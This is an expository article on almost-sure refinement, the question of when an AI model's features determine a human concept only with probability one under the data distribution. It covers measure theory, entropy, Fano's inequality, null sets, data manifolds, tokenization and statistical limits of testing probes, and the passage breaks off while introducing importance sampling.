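# Almost-sure refinement: when an AI's features determine a human concept only on the data distribution

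## What it means for features to determine a concept almost surely

Almost-sure refinement is a relation between two descriptions of the same situation. One description refines another when its value always determines the other's value, as a full postal address determines the country. It does so only *almost surely* when the rule connecting the two values holds with probability one under a stated distribution, but may fail in situations with probability zero under that distribution. The relation comes from probability theory, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used it in 1953 as the basis for an account of what information is.

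It matters for artificial intelligence because a trained model turns each input into a list of internal numbers, and people who want to oversee the model would like to read human concepts from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or whether a scan shows a tumour. They check these readings on examples drawn from some distribution, so even infinitely many examples could, by themselves, show only that the readings match the concept with probability one under that distribution.

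A *state* is one complete way the situation or input could be, and the *state space* is the set of all states. The model's *features* are a function X that assigns to each state what the model's representation records about it. The human *concept* is another function, Y, on the same states. A *decoder* f turns feature values into concept values, and a *probe* is a decoder fitted to labelled examples. Strict refinement holds when any two states with the same features have the same concept value. Almost-sure refinement holds when some decoder satisfies P(f(X) = Y) = 1, where P is the *data distribution*, from which training and test examples come. The states on which f(X) and Y differ form the decoder's *exception set*. Almost-sure refinement allows a non-empty exception set as long as it is a *null set*, meaning a set with probability zero.

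### A gauge and a tank

In a fuel tank with a gauge, for example, the gauge reading is the feature and the content of the tank is the concept. Each is either full or empty, which makes four states.

| Gauge reads | Tank is | Probability under P |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | 0.7 |
| empty | empty | 0.3 |
| full | empty | 0 |
| empty | full | 0 |

The gauge reads "full" in two states, one where the tank is full and one where it is empty. The same features therefore occur with different concept values, so strict refinement fails. A decoder that copies the reading is correct in the two states where the reading matches the tank, which have total probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. It is wrong only when the gauge sticks, which has probability 0, so almost-sure refinement holds.

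The stuck states belong in the model even though they have probability zero under P. The gauge can stick even if it never did during data collection, and the same decoder starts to fail under a distribution that gives the stuck states positive probability. In a finite example, it is still mathematically possible to delete these states and say that the gauge strictly refines the tank on the rest. Deletion stops making sense for continuous quantities. If the state is a number drawn uniformly from the interval [0,1], every state has probability zero, so deleting them all leaves nothing.

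### Partitions and sigma-algebras

The features in the example define a *partition* of the state space, a division into non-overlapping blocks that together cover it. Two states are in the same block when X has the same value in both. *On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) treats such a partition as a state of knowledge. A person who observes X = x learns only that the true state lies in the block belonging to x. X's partition refines Y's when every block of Y's partition is a union of blocks of X's, which restates strict refinement in terms of sets.

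We write each state as a pair of letters, gauge before tank, so FE means the gauge is at full and the tank is empty. The gauge partitions the states into the blocks {FF, FE} and {EF, EE}, and the tank partitions them into {FF, EF} and {FE, EE}. The "tank full" block contains one state from each gauge block, so no union of gauge blocks equals it. If we ignore the null states FE and EF, the two partitions are the same, with blocks {FF} and {EE}.

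All the features together define the partition. Gottwald and Braun illustrate this with two fair coins and the question of whether they show different faces. Seeing one coin leaves the probability at one half, but seeing both determines the answer. A search that checks a model's features one at a time can therefore miss a concept that they determine jointly.

Partitions work poorly when features vary continuously, because there are then uncountably many blocks, and each typically has probability zero. Probability theory instead uses a *sigma-algebra*, a collection of sets of states that includes the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. Its members are called *events*. The sigma-algebra of X, written σ(X), consists of all events of the form "X lies in B", where B is a measurable set of feature values. Informally, these events correspond to the yes-or-no questions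 about the state that someone who knows X could answer. For countable partitions, X's partition refines Y's exactly when σ(X) contains σ(Y).

For uncountable partitions, a finer partition need not generate a larger sigma-algebra. Gottwald and Braun compare two partitions of [0,1]. One splits the interval at 1/2, and the other, which is finer, makes every point its own block. The smallest sigma-algebra containing all the single points consists only of countable sets and sets with countable complement, so it excludes the half-interval [0, 1/2), and the finer partition appears to carry less information. Dubra and Echenique (2004), in *Information is not about measurability*, construct an example in which treating sigma-algebras as information leads a decision-maker to prefer less information to more, and they conclude that sigma-algebras are the wrong model of what a signal conveys. That conclusion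 is too broad for the purpose here, because inclusion again matches refinement, up to null sets, if one uses the sigma-algebra induced by the variable itself instead of the smallest one containing its blocks. The sigma-algebra induced by the variable that gives the exact point, for example, contains every interval. All the definitions below use σ(X) in this sense.

### The Doob–Dynkin lemma, strict and almost sure

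By the Doob–Dynkin lemma, a real-valued concept Y has a measurable decoder f with Y = f(X) in every state if and only if σ(X) contains σ(Y).

If a decoder f exists, the inclusion is immediate, since "Y lies in B" is the same event as "X lies in the set of values that f maps into B". Vidmar's *Lecture notes* (2026) prove the converse by building the decoder from simple pieces. If Y is 1 on a single event of σ(X) and 0 elsewhere, that event has the form "X lies in A", so the decoder outputs 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Sums and increasing limits of decodable functions are decodable, and every non-negative function measurable with respect to σ(X) arises in this way. If a concept also takes negative values, one decodes its positive and negative parts separately and subtracts. The construction puts no limit on how complicated f may be, so a simple probe can fail even when the features determine the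 concept.

In the tank example, σ(X) has four members: the empty set, {FF, FE}, {EF, EE} and the whole space. The event "tank full", {FF, EF}, is not one of them, so the strict lemma correctly implies that no decoder works everywhere.

For the almost-sure version one enlarges σ(X) by null sets, and it matters which ones. The textbook operation of *completing* a sigma-algebra, as Vidmar defines it, adds every subset of the null events that the sigma-algebra already has. Applied to the gauge alone it adds nothing, because the non-empty events in σ(X) have probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 1. One has to add the null sets of the entire state space, which is the convention in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024). Here these are {FE}, {EF} and the two together. Now start from the event "gauge reads full", {FF, FE}, take out FE and put in EF. The result is "tank full", so the enlarged sigma-algebra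 contains it. In general:

There is a measurable f with Y = f(X) almost surely if and only if σ(Y) is contained in the sigma-algebra generated by σ(X) and all P-null sets.

Gottwald and Braun state the same condition in terms of events. For each event C about the concept, there must be an event D about the features with P(C Δ D) = 0, where C Δ D is the set of states in exactly one of C and D.

For a concept Y with finitely many values, this suffices because we can construct f directly. For each value y, choose a set A(y) of feature values such that "X lies in A(y)" and "Y = y" differ only by a null set. The probability that X lies in several of these sets, or in none, is zero. Let f(x) be the y whose set contains x, with any default where several or none do. Then f(X) = Y almost surely. For richer concepts, we also need countably many events to generate the sigma-algebra on the range of f.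 Under that condition, according to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), a function that becomes measurable only after null sets are added equals an ordinary measurable function almost everywhere. Real numbers and finite lists of real numbers meet the condition, so it holds for the concepts people usually care about.

### Shannon's ordering and the entropy test

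When features and concept take finitely many values, a single number decides the matter. The *conditional entropy* of the concept given the features is

H(Y|X) = − Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x),

with the outer sum over feature values and the inner one over concept values. It measures, in bits, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Griffith, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness*, list the equivalence among the basic facts of the subject: Y is almost surely a function of X if and only if H(Y|X) = 0. No term in the sum can be negative once one takes in the minus sign, so the total vanishes only if every p(y|x) is 0 or 1 for each feature value x that has positive probability. Each such x then goes with a single y, and that pairing is the decoder.

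The uncertainty about the tank is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.881 bits, before anyone reads the gauge, and zero afterwards. It would also be zero afterwards if the gauge could never stick. States with probability zero contribute nothing to an entropy, so we cannot use any entropy computed under P to distinguish strict from almost-sure refinement.

Shannon used this relation to order variables. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023) set out this little-known theory with full proofs in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*. In this order, X is above Y when Y = f(X) almost surely for some function f. Banerjee (2014), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, defines the same order by the condition that the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero. Shannon wanted an order because entropy measures only the amount of information. Two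 independent tosses of a fair coin have one bit of entropy each, but neither gives any information about the other. Similarly, a representation may have far more entropy than a concept and still not determine it.

The order is transitive, as Delsol and colleagues verify by composing the decoders. If a camera image determines the gauge reading almost surely, and the gauge reading determines the tank almost surely, then the image determines the tank almost surely, so long as all three statements refer to the same P. The theory treats two variables that determine each other as the same information. This limits its scope, because it can't distinguish the gauge from the tank, which are physically separate but determine each other almost surely under P.

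For a concept Y that varies continuously, such as the number of litres in the tank, the conditional expectation E[Y|X] is more convenient than entropy. Gottwald and Braun characterise it as the function of the features that predicts Y with the smallest mean squared error. If Y has finite variance, the features determine Y almost surely exactly when that error is zero, and E[Y|X] is then the decoder.

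### How far the data fix the decoder

When almost-sure refinement holds, the decoder is unique only almost everywhere. In *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, Ho, Wu and Raad (2026) use the Doob–Dynkin lemma to recover one random variable from another, and show that any two functions that do this must agree almost everywhere. *Latent Process Generator Matching* (2026) uses the lemma with the same qualification. Here "almost everywhere" refers to feature values, weighted by how often P produces them, so two perfect decoders can differ arbitrarily on a set of feature values with total probability zero.

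The original tank example leaves no such freedom. Both readings have positive probability, so the only decoder that fits the data copies the gauge, and it is still wrong in the stuck states. The choice of decoder is no longer unique if the gauge can also go blank, with probability zero under P, while the tank is full or empty. One decoder maps "blank" to full and another maps it to empty. Both satisfy P(f(X) = Y) = 1, and no sample from P, however large, can favour either. No decoder can be right in every blank state, because the tank may be full or empty when the gauge is blank.

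A stuck gauge and a blank one thus cause different problems. When the gauge sticks, the features take a familiar value but have lost the distinction that the concept needs. When it goes blank, they take a value about which the data provided no information. Even the strict lemma doesn't cover values that the features can never take. Taraldsen's *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma* (2018) points out that the lemma yields a function only on the image of the variable, not on the whole space in which its values lie. A neural network probe will return an output for any vector, including vectors that no state produces, but the lemma gives those outputs no meaning.

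With continuous features, two decoders can disagree at uncountably many points and both be correct almost surely. For example, let X be uniform on [0,1]. Remove the open middle third of the interval, then the open middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The remaining points form the Cantor set, which is uncountable but has total length zero, so the decoders can disagree everywhere on it. A null set can also be a whole region where data never occur.

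### Many concepts at once

People usually want to read off several concepts. Suppose the features determine each concept in a sequence Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, … almost surely, with decoders f₁, f₂, f₃, … and exception sets N₁, N₂, N₃, …. *Measure Theory and Integration By and For the Learner* (2017) sets as an exercise the fact that a countable union of null sets is null. This is true because the probability of the union cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which are all zero. All the decoders are therefore right simultaneously outside a single null set. This covers every such concept that a person could define in words, since there are only countably many finite strings of letters.

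Uncountable families of concepts can behave quite differently. For example, if the state is drawn uniformly from [0,1], we can define a concept Y(t), "the state is exactly t", for every number t in the interval. Each of these concepts is false with probability one, so a constant feature determines each of them almost surely, through the decoder that always outputs "false". The decoder for Y(t) is wrong only when the state is t, but in every state exactly one of the decoders is wrong. The true values of all the Y(t) together determine the state exactly, while the constant feature gives no information about it.

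The same example shows how easily one can misread a sigma-algebra that includes null sets. Adding all the null sets to the sigma-algebra of a constant feature produces the collection of events with probability 0 or 1, which Berti, Dreassi and Rigo examine in *A notion of conditional probability and some of its consequences*. Under a continuous distribution, this collection contains each individual state as an event. If having a sigma-algebra meant knowing whether each of its events had occurred, a person with this one would know the state. Yet standard conditioning on it leaves P unchanged. Berti and colleagues call the naive interpretation dangerous. In *Self-conditionally trivial sub-sigma-algebras*, Newman (2023) traces a fairly common but false proof of the Ergodic Decomposition Theorem to an assumption of this kind. The theorem is about splitting the stable distribution of a dynamical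 system into parts that split no further.

Even an uncountable family of concepts can have decoders that share one null exception set. Let Y be the number of litres in the tank, and consider the concepts "more than t litres" for all real t. The concepts with rational t determine the rest, because the tank holds more than t litres exactly when it holds more than q litres for some rational q above t. One can therefore choose decoders for the whole family that are all correct outside a single null set. Berti and colleagues give the general condition. Conditional probabilities give every event in a sigma-algebra its correct value, 0 or 1, outside a single null set if and only if countably many events generate that sigma-algebra after it is restricted to some event of probability one. The sigma-algebra generated by the concepts "exactly t litres" does not meet this condition.

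### Approximate versions

Trained models seldom get anything exactly right, so the definition needs versions that allow for error. In the most direct version, X determines Y *up to error ε* if some decoder f satisfies P(f(X) ≠ Y) ≤ ε. The alternative is to require H(Y|X) to be small. The exception set may now have positive probability, and it can include states that actually occur.

A standard theorem, Fano's inequality, relates the two. If Y has m possible values and a decoder errs with probability ε, then

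H(Y|X) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(m − 1), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The term h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether the decoder is wrong, and the other term bounds the uncertainty about the true value when it is. For a two-valued concept like the tank, m − 1 = 1, so the last term is zero. Suppose the gauge is now wrong one time in a hundred, whichever reading it shows. The matching states then have probabilities 0.693 and 0.297, and the stuck states have probabilities 0.007 and 0.003. Here ε = 0.01, and h(0.01) is about 0.066 + 0.014, or 0.081 bits after rounding the sum. The bound is exact in this case, so about 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the tank remain once the gauge reading is known.

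The inequality is perhaps more useful in reverse. If H(Y|X) is at least 0.081 bits for a two-valued concept, no decoder errs less than 1% of the time. Conditional entropy also gives an upper bound on the best decoder's error. For a two-valued concept, h(p) is at least twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, and averaging this over feature values shows that the best decoder errs with probability at most H(Y|X)/2. A conditional entropy of 0.081 bits therefore puts the best achievable error between 1% and about 4%.

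Both measures change gradually as noise enters, but some quantities based on exact determination change abruptly. Banerjee discusses one of these, the *common information* of Péter Gács and János Körner, which is the largest entropy of any variable that each of two variables determines almost surely. In Banerjee's example, two variables share one full bit when a noise parameter δ is zero and nothing for any positive δ. Similarly, if the tank's gauge never sticks, gauge and tank have all 0.881 bits in common. A graph that links each reading to each tank content that occurs with it then has two separate pieces, full with full and empty with empty. If either stuck state has a probability of one in a billion, a new link joins the pieces and the common information drops to zero, although the gauge is as good as ever for any practical purpose. For a real model, ε or H(Y|X) is more useful to report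 than a bare verdict on exact refinement, which could depend on a single odd case.

Allowing error also causes a problem when there are many concepts. The union of countably many null exception sets is still null, but the union of many sets with small positive probability can have a large probability. If each of 10,000 decoders errs with probability 1 in 10,000 and their exception sets don't overlap, then one of the decoders is wrong in almost every state.

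## Three kinds of exception: thin sets, unvisited regions and rare states

A set of states has a probability only relative to a distribution. Consider the vertical line u = 1/2 in a square whose points have coordinates u and v between 0 and 1. The line has probability zero under a distribution spread evenly over the square. If the distribution is instead spread evenly along the line, the line has probability one and the rest of the square has probability zero, even though it contains all of the area. If a program picks a point evenly from the square but rounds u down to two decimals, the line has probability 1/100. A claim that a decoder fails "with probability zero" is therefore incomplete unless it names the distribution.

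Once P is fixed, a decoder's exceptions may not appear in the data for three reasons. *Thin sets* have zero volume in the input space. *Unvisited regions* can fill almost all of the input space, but they have probability zero because the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. *Rare states* have positive probability and go unseen only because samples are finite. A decoder that fails only on thin sets or in unvisited regions still satisfies P(f(X) = Y) = 1, but one that fails on rare states meets only the approximate version of the definition.

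### Thin sets

Suppose the state is a point spread evenly over the square, the concept is "u is at least 1/2", and the only feature is whether u exceeds 1/2. A decoder that repeats the feature is right everywhere except on the line u = 1/2, where the concept is true but the feature is "no". Strict refinement fails because the feature is also "no" at u = 0.3, where the concept is false. Almost-sure refinement holds because the line has zero area, so the state has zero probability of falling on it. The same is true under any other distribution that has a density over the square.

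Exact ties like this occur at the boundary of almost any category that varies with a continuous quantity. They usually still have probability zero when the data fill only a surface inside the input space. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) explains that a boundary that cuts across a k-dimensional surface meets it in a set of dimension k − 1. If the boundary runs along the data instead, ties can have positive probability. For example, when all the data lie on the line u = 1/2, every input is a tie.

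Thin sets arise with continuous quantities, which computers only approximate. If a program stores u as a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, with all values equally likely, it produces exactly 1/2 about once in 17 million draws, so the tie is a rare state rather than a thin set. In the continuous model, adding a little random noise to an input on the line moves it off the line with probability one.

### Unvisited regions

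Machine-learning researchers often assume the *data-manifold* picture, in which natural data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the space that contains them. An image in the ImageNet collection consists of 150,528 numbers, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that 26 to 43 dimensions are enough to describe how the images vary locally. If the images lay exactly on such a surface, they would have zero volume in the space of all possible inputs, and nearly every possible input would lie off the surface.

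An example in the plane shows what goes wrong there. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, consider data points (x, y) that all lie on the line y = 0, and a target that depends only on x. If the target is 2x and the formula being fitted is ax + by, the squared error on a data point is (ax + b·0 − 2x)², which doesn't depend on b. Gradient descent changes a coefficient only if the error depends on it, so training brings a to 2 and leaves b at its initial value.

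If b started at 0, the fitted formula is right in the whole plane. If it started at 3, the formula is wrong at every point off the line. At (1, −1), for example, it gives −1, but the target is 2. Both formulas fit the data exactly. Here the features are x and y, so a decoder that is right everywhere exists, but fitting the data doesn't guarantee finding it. Suppose instead that the model keeps only the number 2x + 3y. This feature still determines the target almost surely, because it equals 2x on the line. But (1, −1) and (−1/2, 0) have the same feature value, −1, and different targets, so no decoder can be right at both.

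More data from the line do not help. Generalization to a new point is *ambiguous*, in Thomas Cover's sense, when two classifiers agree on every labelled point but disagree about the new one. One usually expects this ambiguity to disappear as labelled points accumulate, but *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that it can persist when the data have zero volume. For the concept "x is positive", with data on the line, every point off the line stays ambiguous however many labelled points are added, because one can always tilt a straight boundary through the origin to put that point on either side.

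Larger networks have the same problem. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks with one hidden layer, trained on data from a flat subspace. Training leaves the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace at their random initial values. When the unused dimensions sufficiently outnumber the neurons, a small step perpendicular to the subspace reverses the network's classification with high probability, although the step brings the input no closer to any example of the other class. Smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust, so its behaviour off the subspace depends on these training choices as well as on the data.

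Real data lie only approximately in a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 components account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. In their own example, He and colleagues calculate that if the data scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the best b is no longer arbitrary. For a target that is not exactly linear, however, the error in b is typically of order 1/(σ√N) with N examples, so holding it to a fixed size takes on the order of 1/σ² examples. At σ = 0.01 that is about 10,000 examples for a single coefficient, so a region that the data barely enter can be almost as poorly constrained as one they never enter.

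The distribution's support separates unvisited regions, which lie outside it, from thin sets, which lie inside it. *Learning Without Training* (2026) defines the support as the set of points around which every ball, however small, has positive probability. A tie at u = 1/2 lies in the support of the even distribution on the square, because every ball around it has positive probability. The point (1, −1) lies outside the support of the data on the line, because a ball of radius 1/2 around it doesn't touch the line. The test fails for some contrived distributions. For example, a distribution that gives positive probability to every fraction between 0 and 1, and none to any other number, has the whole interval as its support, including the irrational numbers.

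### Rare states

Suppose the tank's gauge has a one-in-a-million chance of sticking at each reading, independently of the others. A state with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100,000, this is about 9.5%. About nine in ten test sets of that size would contain no stuck gauge, and a decoder that copies the gauge would score 100% on them. Over ten million readings in use, it would be wrong about ten times.

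*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the chance that a language model solves a problem at least once in n attempts. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, the base model answered 12% correctly in a single attempt, but with 2,048 attempts per problem it solved every one at least once. Someone who had given the model only one attempt at each problem could easily have concluded that it couldn't solve most of them.

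### Text

Text needs separate treatment because strings are discrete and volume plays no part. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score zᵢ for each token i and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has positive probability at every step. The probability of a finite string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end marker, so it is positive too. This argument covers only finite strings. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, show that in pathological cases some probability leaks onto infinite sequences, though this does not happen in many popular model families.

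Under the model's own untruncated distribution, therefore, the empty set is the only null set of finite strings. If the states are finite strings, almost-sure refinement under that distribution is the same as strict refinement, and any exception is rare instead of null. However, no practical sample could confirm that there are no exceptions. A string of 20 tokens, each with probability 1/1,000, has probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Wu and colleagues call completions this deep in the tail effectively invisible under finite sampling.

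Many systems use a *truncated* sampler instead of sampling from the full softmax. At each step, the sampler picks a set of allowed tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and sets the rest to exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes rules for choosing this set, including top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set whose probabilities total at least p. If four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first two, with new probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Any string that needs one of the other two tokens at that step then has probability zero.

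A string that the sampler would never write may still be ordinary. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a high enough threshold discards every token that cannot occur in the true language, provided the model does not underestimate any token's log-probability by too much. But thresholds also discard some tokens that can occur, and a user can type a string containing them into a prompt.

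Preparing a dataset also creates null strings. If a filter deletes every document that contains a certain phrase, strings with that phrase have probability zero under the filtered data, but a softmax model trained on those data still gives them positive probability. Tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens, creates null strings too. GPT-2's tokenizer always encodes the word "the" as a single token, although the tokens for "t" and "he" spell the same word. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such alternative spellings noncanonical. They never appear in training data, however large the corpus, but an ordinary model can generate them. Testing a decoder only on the tokenizer's output leaves it untested on these strings, even though they look normal to a person reading them.

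### Why a null event can still matter

Newman argues that null events can be ignored in practice. Posterior probabilities may be undefined there, but a randomly selected state has no real chance of landing in one. The argument fails if something other than P selects the state, or if what people do outside null events depends on what would happen in them.

Game theorists met the problem when they tried to define knowledge in terms of probability. *Common Knowledge with Probability 1* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) gives an example with three states, ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Two people would both be told if ω₃ occurred. Bayes' rule does not determine what they should then believe, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. They can therefore ignore the news and keep assigning probability 1/2 to each of ω₁ and ω₂, as they do in the example, without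 contradicting the prior. The paper defines knowing an event as assigning it posterior probability one, so neither person knows that ω₃ has occurred, even after being told.

To rule this out, they add a condition called *properness*, which requires people to give posterior probability one to whatever they have been told, even if its prior probability was zero. In the example, this fully determines the posterior, because the news singles out one state. It determines much less for the fuel gauge that can go blank with probability zero. Someone who sees the blank gauge must believe that it is blank, but may assign any probability from 0 to 1 to the tank being full.

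*Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) takes an alternative approach that avoids the choice by treating any two events that differ by a null set as the same event. Its results then hold whichever posterior one picks on null events, but it no longer makes sense to ask what someone believes in a particular state unless that state has positive probability. This limitation is acceptable for statements that need only hold with probability one, but not for anyone who wants to know what a decoder will do with a particular strange input.

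Kajii and Morris also discuss an example in which conclusions change sharply once null states acquire probability. Two people each see a number between 0 and 1, with the ends of the interval joined. If the numbers are always equal, all the probability lies on the diagonal of a square. Any event that occurs is then common belief, meaning that both people are sure of it, both are sure that both are sure, and so on. If the numbers can instead differ by up to ε, an event that excludes everything near some stretch of the diagonal is never common belief once ε is small enough. This holds even if being "sure" requires only some fixed probability above one half. The first result depends on states off the diagonal having a probability of exactly zero.

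Null events can even determine what happens with probability one. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. It gets 0 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates it, and −1 if it enters and the incumbent starts a price war. If the firm expects a price war, it stays out. Entry then has probability zero, but the firm stays out because of how it expects the incumbent to respond to entry. If the incumbent would lose by fighting, the threat is not credible and the firm should enter. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore require every decision to be optimal for the rest of the game, even at points the players never reach, and require players to have beliefs at those points too. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, say that an important reason to consider such points is to eliminate non-credible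 threats. Brandenburger and Dekel note that the definition of sequential equilibrium assumes properness.

Green (2012), in *Events Concerning Knowledge*, reports a related result from Elchanan Ben-Porath. Common knowledge and its probability-one counterpart, common certainty, differ only by an event with prior probability zero, but the difference is crucial to whether one can justify backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first.

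One can also rank null events instead of treating them all alike. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, surveys three ways to do so: take conditional probabilities as basic, allow infinitely small probabilities, or use a sequence of distributions in order of priority. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, develop the third approach, using a die as an example. The first distribution covers landings on a face, the second landings on an edge, and the third landings on a corner. Someone who learns that the die did not land on a face uses the second distribution. Edges also break ties between bets, so a bet that pays $1 on face 2 or any edge beats one that pays $1 on face 1, but loses to one that pays any more than $1 on face 1. They add that which actions count as unlikely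 in a game depends on the equilibrium, so the same set of events can be null in one equilibrium and ordinary in another.

### Sorting a suspected exception

1. Name the distribution and describe the exception as a set of states, such as "the gauge is stuck". A single state will not do if the distribution is continuous.
2. Ask whether the process that generates the states can produce this set with positive probability. If it can, the exception is a rare state, however small the number. The answer has to come from how the data arise, because a sample without the exception is compatible with either answer. For text, check the filters, the tokenizer and the sampling rule.
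3. If the probability is zero, look at small neighbourhoods of the states. If all of them have positive probability, the exception is a thin set. If a state has a neighbourhood with probability zero, it belongs to an unvisited region. Null strings always do, since a string has no other strings arbitrarily close to it. Split the exception if it contains states of both sorts.
4. Repeat these steps for the deployment distribution. A noncanonical string is unvisited in the training data but rare in the model's own output. Where both distributions give the exception positive probability, density ratios help to show how much more often it will occur.

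## Testing on samples whether a model's features determine a concept

To test almost-sure refinement on a trained model, a researcher fixes the distribution, labels examples drawn from it, fits a probe to some of them and measures the probe's error on the rest. The researcher then compares the result with how well simple inputs already predict the labels and how well the whole input could predict them, and repeats the test under a shifted distribution. The score can still look good after a mistake at any of these steps.

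### Choosing the distribution, the labels and the probe

A score holds only for the distribution the test examples were drawn from, so results from different distributions are hard to compare. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, surveyed papers on probes that predict whether a language model's output is reliable. No two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and 54% tested only one kind of distribution shift.

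The labels determine which concept is being tested, so a probe can do well by one measure of correctness and no better than chance by another. Stacey and colleagues scored the quality of answers in several ways, including AlignScore, a program that checks factual consistency with a reference answer, and a second language model used as a judge. They measured how well a probe ranked answers from unreliable to reliable, on a scale where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. On long answers to biomedical questions, a probe trained on the judge's labels scored 0.69 against the judge but −0.08 against AlignScore.

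The probe has settings, such as the *layer* of the network, or stage of processing, from which it takes its features. Trying thirty layers and reporting the best test score will overstate the result. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) avoid this in *Legible Failures* by splitting 600 examples into three equal parts. They fit probes on one part, choose the layer on another and report results only on the last. For 10 of their 16 models, repeating the procedure with a different random seed changed which layer they chose.

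A probe can also be too simple to express the decoder it has to find. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports an example from a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of only 0.74, but a linear probe for whether each square was "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 0.99. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other. As long as the features record the turn, they therefore come close to determining the colours too, but through a nonlinear decoder.

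### What a test without errors establishes

Suppose the probe makes no errors on n independent test examples. If its true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which bounds the error rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence when a test on n samples finds no errors. A thousand error-free examples give a bound of about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. The 95% confidence means that if the true error rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no errors. It is not the probability that this particular probe's error rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on how plausible a low error rate was before the test. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two.

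The examples must be independent draws from P. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 video frames from only 20 recordings, and the probe is either right on every frame of a recording or wrong on every frame. Then n is 20, and the bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%. Frames from one recording can also end up in both the training and the test data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots, prevents this by splitting its data by whole episodes.

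The probe must also be fixed before the test. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train each type of probe from 100 random starting points and choose among them using separate validation data. If they had instead searched the 100 for one that made no errors on the test set, there would have been up to 100 chances for a bad probe to pass by luck, and the bound would have weakened to ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n.

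An error-free test therefore supports the approximate version of refinement, in which the features determine the concept with an error rate of at most 3/n. For a two-valued concept tested on 1,000 examples without error, Fano's inequality implies that the concept's conditional entropy given the features is at most about 0.03 bits, again with 95% confidence.

No test on a finite sample can establish that the features determine the concept almost surely. With probability one, a decoder that is almost surely right makes no errors on a sample of n inputs, so a test that passes such decoders has to pass error-free samples. But a decoder with an error rate of 1/(100n) also makes no errors on about 99% of such samples, so it usually passes too. A much larger sample would probably reveal that decoder's errors, but not those of a decoder with a still lower error rate. Ruling out every nonzero error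 rate requires an argument that doesn't come from the sample, such as a proof about how the data arise.

A single genuine error shows that the tested decoder is not almost surely right, since an event with probability zero would not have turned up in the sample. Another decoder might still be. Ruling out every decoder takes two examples with the same features but different concept values, such as a gauge that reads "full" over a full tank and later over an empty one. Continuous features almost never repeat exactly, so some function fits any finite sample perfectly. A sample can then count against refinement only if one assumes something about the decoder, for example that it changes smoothly.

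### Probabilities too small to sample

Plain sampling also fails to distinguish one small error rate from another. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that an event much rarer than 1/n almost never occurs in n samples, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton looked for better ways to estimate the probability that a small language model ranks one particular token highest as the next token, when the input is a random string from a specified distribution, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. So that they could check the estimates, they used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities and picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to about 66,000 runs of the model.

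*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and corrects for the change:

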